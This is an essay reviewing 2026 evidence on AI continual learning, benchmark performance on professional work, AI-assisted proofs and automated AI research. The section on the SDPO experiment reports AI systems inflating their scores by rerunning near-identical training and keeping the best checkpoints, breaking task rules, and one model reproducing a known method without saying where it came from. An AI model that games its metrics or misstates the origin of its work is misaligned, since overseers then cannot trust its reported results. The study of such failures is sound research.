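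Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour makes two million words, or roughly 2.7 million tokens. That is not far above the one to two million tokens that several companies' models can already hold. But video takes about a million tokens an hour, so a screen recording of the same period would come to a billion tokens. Long contexts also take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window. A million tokens would therefore take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Newer designs compress this, but keeping a record of everything that happened at a firm would still be a very expensive way to remember simple facts, such as which customer pays late.

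As a compromise, many agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, now write down useful procedures, often called "skills", and read them before later tasks. Patel doubts that such notes are enough. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes instructions for the next beginner, who fails and adds more. He argues that no amount of text would let any of them play well on the first attempt. That seems right for the saxophone, but a lot of office knowledge is easier to write down than how to play an instrument.

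Experiments with notes have had mixed results. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested small models with skills that software had compiled from successful past runs. On the EnterpriseOps-Gym test, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 45.3% of tasks with these skills at its lowest reasoning effort, compared with 35.8% without them at its highest. On another test, τ³, the extra reasoning helped it more than the skills did. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons from one model's work were also useful to other models, so a firm could keep those lessons when it changed its AI supplier.

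*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. In 14 of 15 comparisons, agents that kept their experience did better than agents that started fresh each time. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.61. Much of the gain was on questions with one short, exact answer, so the agent may partly have been learning what form of answer the graders accepted. Keeping the earlier conversation and feedback worked about as well as having agents write down skills.

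More experience doesn't always help. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. One practice task raised their success on harder tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%, but adding up to five more did not consistently improve it further. The agents used one fairly small model, so stronger ones might do better, but employers expect a human apprentice to keep improving after the first day.

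The closest test to a real job is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 sequences of five linked assignments, covering 89 professional roles. In one sequence, an engineer's team uses an old processor design. The agent must identify which later bug fixes affect it, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the result for security and write a notice for customers. The agents could keep notes, but their weights stayed fixed. Even with one chance to revise failed work, the best of 17 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of sequences.

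These figures probably make the agents look worse at learning than they are. An assignment passes only if the work meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. An agent that met each item 98% of the time, independently, would pass an assignment on its first attempt only 58% of the time. A failed assignment also ends the sequence, and all later assignments count as failures. The exam's designers acknowledge that to measure the value of retained knowledge, they would need to compare these agents with agents whose memory they erased before each sequence. So the result shows that the agents of summer 2026 could not reliably do long sequences of professional work, but not how much of that failure came from poor learning.

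### Learning on the job

Patel has argued since 2025 that models can't replace whole employees because they lack continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over 100 hours trying to get models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also had flaws at first, but they improved by noticing what his audience liked. A model lost his corrections when the session ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

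Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought that something else was holding models back at most useful tasks. In programming, for example, they were often confused or bad at carrying out a plan. He also thought that human learning differed from theirs mainly in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning, but they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each case. Patel later strengthened his claim in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), arguing that nobody could automate "even a single job" with a predefined set of skills, because the tasks change from day to day.

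Patel's position in 2026 is easy to misread because he presents the AI companies' case so fairly. In *The data black hole* he agrees that inefficient training need not prevent AI from automating common office tasks, since the cost is spread over billions of sessions. In an essay later that month, he starts with the companies' further claim that continual learning may be unnecessary if models learn well enough within a session, then argues against it. Most of what a model needs to know about a particular workplace appears only after it starts work there, and he thinks the useful part has to go back into the weights. But models learn inefficiently when their weights are updated, and one workplace produces little data. Patel therefore sees continual learning and learning efficiency as closely connected problems.

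Patel discusses a possible solution called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model with the whole session in its context window has information that the original model lacks. Developers have the original model attempt the work without that history, then adjust its weights so that its predictions come closer to those of the model with the history. This method doesn't require an automatic check of the final result, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one grade at the end. Patel also suggests that models might build simulations of a workplace and train in them, though he considers this much more speculative.

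He imagines that by the end of 2027, a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and then store what it learned in its weights. This scenario falls short of the effortless, human-like learning he had forecast for 2032. But he clearly thinks the obstacle is easier to overcome than he did a year earlier.

Some early evidence supports updating weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that meet each situation only once, as real workers do. On one adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than relying on the context window, though the agents had to reuse stored experience several times to learn efficiently. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data on 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Models that learned each new configuration while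 retaining the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with other methods. Predicting machine maintenance is much narrower than a manager's job, but the models did adapt as the work changed.

Even if continual learning works, the number of positions that share each lesson will matter. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, notes that a large model runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once, more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3. A big company could make enough requests to run a private version of the weights efficiently, but one person with a private version might get less than a hundredth as much work from the same computing power. AI companies could instead pool lessons from many customers, and Patel expects them to offer discounts to customers who allow it. But firms will be least willing to share the knowledge that makes them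 better than their rivals.

### Work that is easy to check

Catalini and colleagues argue that the important division for AI agents is between work that people can measure and work that they can't, whereas economists used to expect machines to take over routine work first. Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing and data improve, with the cost of verifying the result, which takes scarce human time. The first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that wrote short pieces of code, whose results people can check in seconds. On this view, a difficult and prestigious task with a clear measure of success is more exposed to automation than a simple task without one.

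This is a theoretical model, but it fits how AI systems learn. Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so a reliable check makes a system easier to train and its work easier to trust. Patel's example of computer use shows that a check isn't always enough. Anyone can see whether an online order went through, but models learned such tasks slowly because they couldn't practice them thousands of times.

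Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, since competition may push firms to use the systems anyway. They also expect fewer people to be able to check the work, because junior staff become experts by doing the routine tasks that firms automate first. A company could replace its trainee accountants this year without trouble and find in fifteen years that nobody is left who can tell when the system's accounts are wrong.

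## How much paid work can AI do today, and what does that show?

In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. Test scores can rise this fast while profits barely change because employers pay for more than finishing tasks that someone else has prepared.

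### Prepared tasks and the cost of checking them

OpenAI built GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test AI models on paid office work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Another expert in the occupation compares the model's product with the professional's, without being told which is which.

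The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work on the 220 public tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A model equal to the professionals would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in the model's favor. The expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some of the verdicts depend on the grader's taste.

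The grading itself took more than an hour per comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's economic return on energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours for an expert to do one of the public tasks from scratch, so checking can take a large fraction of the time that the work does. Suppose an expert checks a model's attempt and does the task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. If the task takes H hours, checking takes R hours and the attempt is acceptable with probability p, the expert spends on average

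**R + (1 − p) × H**

hours. This is less than H only if p is greater than R / H. With an hour of checking, the break-even point is 1 / 2.34, or 43%. A model with a 47.6% success rate would save the expert about 5% of the time, and one with a 90% success rate would save 47%. If checking took ten minutes, even the weaker model would save 40%. An hour is probably too long for ordinary checking, since GDPval's graders ranked at least two products and wrote justifications, but the saving clearly depends on the reviewer as well as the model.

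### Whole projects from the freelance market

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested larger pieces of work. They bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

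Many of the 2025 failures were crude. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which reports about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These are percentages of projects, and the percentage of pay can be quite different. Manus, which led in 2025 by completing 2.5% of projects, earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the whole set had cost, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The index also excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), teamwork (such as project management), and work whose success takes time to judge. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score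 100% and still do worse than people at these kinds of work.

The score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets 75.5% on multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 41.4% for that model on AutomationBench, another test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores only 12% on their tasks. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. These numbers don't show whether AI can do 12%, 41% or 75% of professional work, because none of the tests samples the economy in proportion to hours or pay.

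### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt most of the tasks, and their successful attempts determine each task's length. METR then fits a curve for each model, which in simplified notation is:

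**p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Employers usually need a higher success rate. If β is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks no longer than a quarter of its horizon.

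*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The growth trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,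 found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the recent growth is more impressive than the same growth was a few years ago.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any job with an eight-hour day. Most of its tasks involve software, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. The people who set the task times also had no background in the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered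 none of the designs useful.

### The same agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports how often agents complete tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

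METR's curve, drawn through the two October figures, reaches 50% at about two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI for the same models.

Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR checks that its tasks are well specified, whereas a busy researcher may assign one that nobody could complete as described. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. But OpenAI's tasks are real assignments at a company that knows its models well, so they are better evidence about jobs than a 27-hour horizon on prepared problems.

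Performance at OpenAI also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

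### More code, and perhaps more programmers

Software should show the effects of AI early, because agents perform best there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is a large effect in a real workplace, though developers can partly meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes.

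The gains shrink at later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the increase in coding activity either.

This could happen because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, a figure invented to fit the result, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so releases rise by 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would rise by only 56%. Another possible explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. In either case, a large gain in one task leads to only a small gain in the product.

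In June 2024, Chollet forecast that there would be more software engineers in five years, which can't be checked until June 2029. The early evidence is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, with no similar decline among older developers. The profession could keep growing for some time while hiring fewer beginners. The records end before the agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how those agents are affecting employment.

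As with compilers, growth in the profession wouldn't show that its work is too novel to automate. If AI halved the labor needed for each feature and customers wanted three times as many features, employment would rise by half even if the work were routine. Employment could also fall without AI having become a good learner, since demand might have stopped growing.

Few firms outside the technology industry have adopted AI as extensively as the one that He and colleagues studied. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and that the share is above 60% only in fields such as computing and publishing. Businesses that already use AI are using it more. OpenAI's economists found that weekly requests to the company's frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November,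 Newsroom America reported.

### Is slow learning what keeps workers employed?

In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, an agent answers a client's question correctly but still does the job badly. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly says that she can get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains on either date. But the break usually requires the seller to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years, so Anna will lose it if the sale is delayed past August 2027. The agent doesn't mention this deadline, though a careful accountant would.

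The agent failed even though it knew the residence requirement and had applied it to both dates. It's not clear that remembering Anna's earlier tax returns would have helped. The agent answered her question without noticing that she should have asked a different one.

Unreliability is also easy to confuse with poor learning. METR ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show unreliability. On the tasks it always failed, the agent lacked some necessary ability or information that a person might have acquired while doing the task.

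Missing information matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context for the GDPval tasks, the models did worse. An employer can fix part of this by writing better instructions, even if the model never learns to find things out for itself. Slow adoption matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and without help the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

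A study could isolate learning on the job by giving an agent and a new employee the same work, files and feedback for several months. If the agent started level with the employee and then fell behind, the likely cause would be weak learning, whereas a gap that was there on the first day and stayed constant would have another cause. None of the measurements above makes this comparison. ContinualSkillBench found that agents usually do better when they keep their experience, but it did not compare them with human employees.

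The Remote Labor Index comes closest to separating learning from the other causes. Its briefs and files contain what the freelancer needed, and each project stands alone, so getting to know a client over several months would help little. Weak learning on the job therefore can't explain much of the 97.5% failure rate in 2025. The best score then rose to 41.3% even though models still did no lasting learning after release. Developers had improved the models before release, as the performance school would expect. This is fairly strong evidence that a slow learner can take over self-contained projects, but weak evidence about permanent jobs, where knowledge of one firm accumulates for years.

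### Does any current system meet the charter's standard?

OpenAI's charter requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the answer depends on which work one counts.

| Work counted | Met in December 2026? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All paid work, including physical work | No | Robots still can't do most complex, open-ended physical tasks |
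| Work that employers have actually handed over | No | Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI at all |
| Whole office jobs, without supervision | No | Agents at OpenAI fail at most tasks of two hours or more unless someone helps |
| Remote freelance projects | Not yet | Claude Fable 5.2 completes 41.3%, and the index leaves out teamwork and client contact |
| Self-contained office tasks that a person specifies and checks | Probably | GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons a year ago, and models have improved since |

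The "probably" in the last row depends on a generous reading of the charter. Tying with a professional is not outperforming one, and a system that needs someone to prepare each task and check the result is hardly "highly autonomous". GDPval also has about the same number of tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn, so a high score doesn't show that models can do most office work, measured by hours or by pay.

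AI comes closer to the standard when compared on price, but the price has to include checking and correcting its work. Current models may already be cheaper than an expert for a two-hour task that the expert can check in ten minutes, but they may cost more than they save on the coding tasks that agents at OpenAI fail three times out of four.

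## Could a data-hungry system make discoveries and speed up AI research?

Most of the paid tasks that AI systems now do well resemble tasks people have done many times before. A discovery has no earlier examples to learn from, so the efficiency school expects a data-hungry system to fail to make one. On this view, such a system can recombine patterns from its training, sometimes in ways that look original, but a real advance requires working out something unfamiliar from a few clues, which only an efficient learner can do.

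In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they did badly when researchers asked them to come up with new methods in AI research.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The zeta function encodes this spread. The hypothesis is that all the inputs at which the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any large number stays about as close as it can to a simple estimate.

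In the summer of 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude, drawing on decades of their work, raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents, while people offered little more than encouragement. Anthropic published a list of the abandoned routes, with verdicts such as "no-go", "underdetermined" and "essentially a known theorem".

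On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. His announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to the right full-scale situation. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

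The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To limit how many points can lie on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d / m points, and a larger m gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians usually detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect from a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be: √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand links if X is a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

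The efficiency school could call this recombination, with some justification. Stepanov's method was old, theta lifts were known, and Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6 with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced. But most human proofs also combine known ideas. If recombination can settle the best-known problem in mathematics, the prediction that data-hungry systems can't produce "real" novelty rules out very little that matters outside the science of intelligence.

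The school's stronger reply is that Alpöge chose the ideas and the setting, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found them alone. The August result is better evidence on this point because people guided it much less. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that Claude's work showed AI to be "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", beyond solving the specific problems people give it.

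### Other problems, easier and harder to search

Some mathematical problems suit a machine that can try many possibilities. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can run a set of polynomial formulas backward. A single counterexample disproves the conjecture, and anyone can check it by calculation. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

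The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is harder to dismiss in this way. It concerns how many edges one must walk along to get from one corner to another of a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. A 100-dimensional cube has 200 sides and about 10³⁰ corners, but no walk between two corners needs more than 100 edges. The conjecture was that the longest necessary walk never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. No single shape can refute this, so a disproof needs an infinite family of shapes whose walks outgrow every such power, and a proof that they do. OpenAI released an AI disproof on November 24, and it passed the computer checker Lean. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization.

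It can be hard to establish whose idea a result was. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one, Scientific American reported. OpenAI denied the allegation. On the day of the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

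### How checking lets search replace learning

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, mathematicians and programmers had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks, which confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

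A checker like this greatly reduces the need for good judgment. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A person with excellent judgment, whose attempts succeed one time in 10, has a 95% chance of at least one success in 29 attempts. A system whose attempts succeed one time in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts to have the same chance. If each attempt takes little time and compute, the system can make up for its worse judgment by making about 100 times as many.

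Checking helps even more when a system can check an argument step by step. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the system has a one-in-ten chance of getting each right. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is one in 10²⁰. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about 200 attempts at single steps to finish the proof.

All this depends on the checker being reliable. If a checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad attempts, then from the system's 3,000 attempts it would accept about 30 wrong results along with about three correct ones. Only 9% of the accepted results would be correct, and someone would have to find out which. Like reinforcement learning, the search also works only if p is above zero. Lean also doesn't show which intermediate steps are worth attempting, and choosing them was a large part of what Alpöge contributed.

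Search can also produce proofs that nobody understands. By November 25 there was a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, so the original was more than 200 times longer than necessary. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it didn't prove. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that earlier result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". This is a serious loss for mathematicians, though it matters less to anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

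### Asking AI to invent a training method

AI research should suit AI systems, because most of it consists of writing programs and running them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a well-defined AI research problem. Human researchers had recently published a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for training, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

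On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and leaving out results that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both systems also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. So the scores, though computed automatically, were a much weaker check than Lean, which never accepts a wrong proof by chance.

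Newer models, which had probably read about SDPO in training, still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. This doesn't fit the efficiency school's explanation very well, because applying a known method shouldn't require a new idea. These systems struggle to carry out a research project even when they have a known method to try.

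### Asking AI to answer an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less defined task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

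The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their first hypotheses were also close to the ones the human researchers had started with, but the agents dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

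The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. The agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsh because they had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The experiments predate the strongest current models.

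### Slow feedback and taste

Another experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly the opposite result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce known faults in a model, such as deception or flattery. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw its scores on public tests and tried again. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

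Because the model was the same, the difference between the tasks probably explains much of the difference in results. With a score every half hour, the agents could try different approaches and keep what worked. When the question was open, a bad choice of dataset on the first day might have had no consequences until the authors read the paper. The comparison is imperfect because eight hours may be too short for people to do their best work.

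Slow feedback doesn't explain the SDPO result so easily, because that task had an automatic score. The compute needed for each attempt may be part of the explanation. At half an hour on one GPU per attempt, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 6,000 attempts. If a serious test of a new training method took 100 GPU-hours, the same amount of compute would allow only 30, and chance could easily hide a small improvement. But this can't explain why newer models failed to rebuild a method they had already learned.

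The other common explanation is taste, a sense of which questions matter and what evidence would settle them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favorable or borderline for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference and low in novelty. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions. Still, they fit the pattern in mathematics, where people had supplied the taste in advance. Claude did not have to work out that the Riemann hypothesis was important. Similarly, someone had already decided what the tests for deception should measure.

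Poor taste may itself result from inefficient learning. A scientist develops taste from perhaps a few dozen projects, some of which take years to succeed or fail. Today's training methods need far more examples than that, and nobody has them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to supply the missing feedback, if the reviewers were reliable. But their experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize good research or just reject everything, because both of the agents' papers were bad.

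The efficiency school's prediction therefore seems wrong as a general claim but useful in a narrower form. A data-hungry system can make major discoveries where attempts take little time or money and can be checked reliably. Where each attempt takes a lot of time or money and experts must judge the result, a system that learned more from each one would have a large advantage. Much of AI research may be of the first kind. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that this isn't in the smaller model's 81-page technical document.

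### The data-bottleneck argument

If AI systems took over AI research completely, each generation could build a better successor, which could build the next one even faster. The statistician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion in 1965. Many forecasts assume that an explosion inside one company would soon produce systems better than people at everything. According to the data-bottleneck argument, fast progress in AI research wouldn't carry over to other work this way, because the systems would need a large number of examples for each new job.

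Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they can practice, and that AI companies have no way to let them practice most things. The internet is full of writing about running companies or negotiating treaties, but it has few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Programming is an exception because the work itself is text. For most other jobs, Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

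He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Automated researchers who had never managed a company couldn't tell whether their simulated company was realistic, so they might raise their test scores without improving the skill. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to this problem, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It already happens in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass a well-known test's automatic grading. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a simulator can't show which new product customers will buy, because the customers don't know yet.

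### Inventing an efficient learner

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that automating the whole economy with today's algorithms would take enormous amounts of data. But it argues that automated researchers wouldn't have to use today's algorithms. They would only need to invent a learner at least as efficient as a person, which could then learn every other job from about as many examples as a person needs.

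A learning algorithm invented in a data center might also work outside it. Like Chollet, Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it for string theory. Researchers could test this by developing a learning algorithm on programming and mathematics, then trying it on accounting software or online games.

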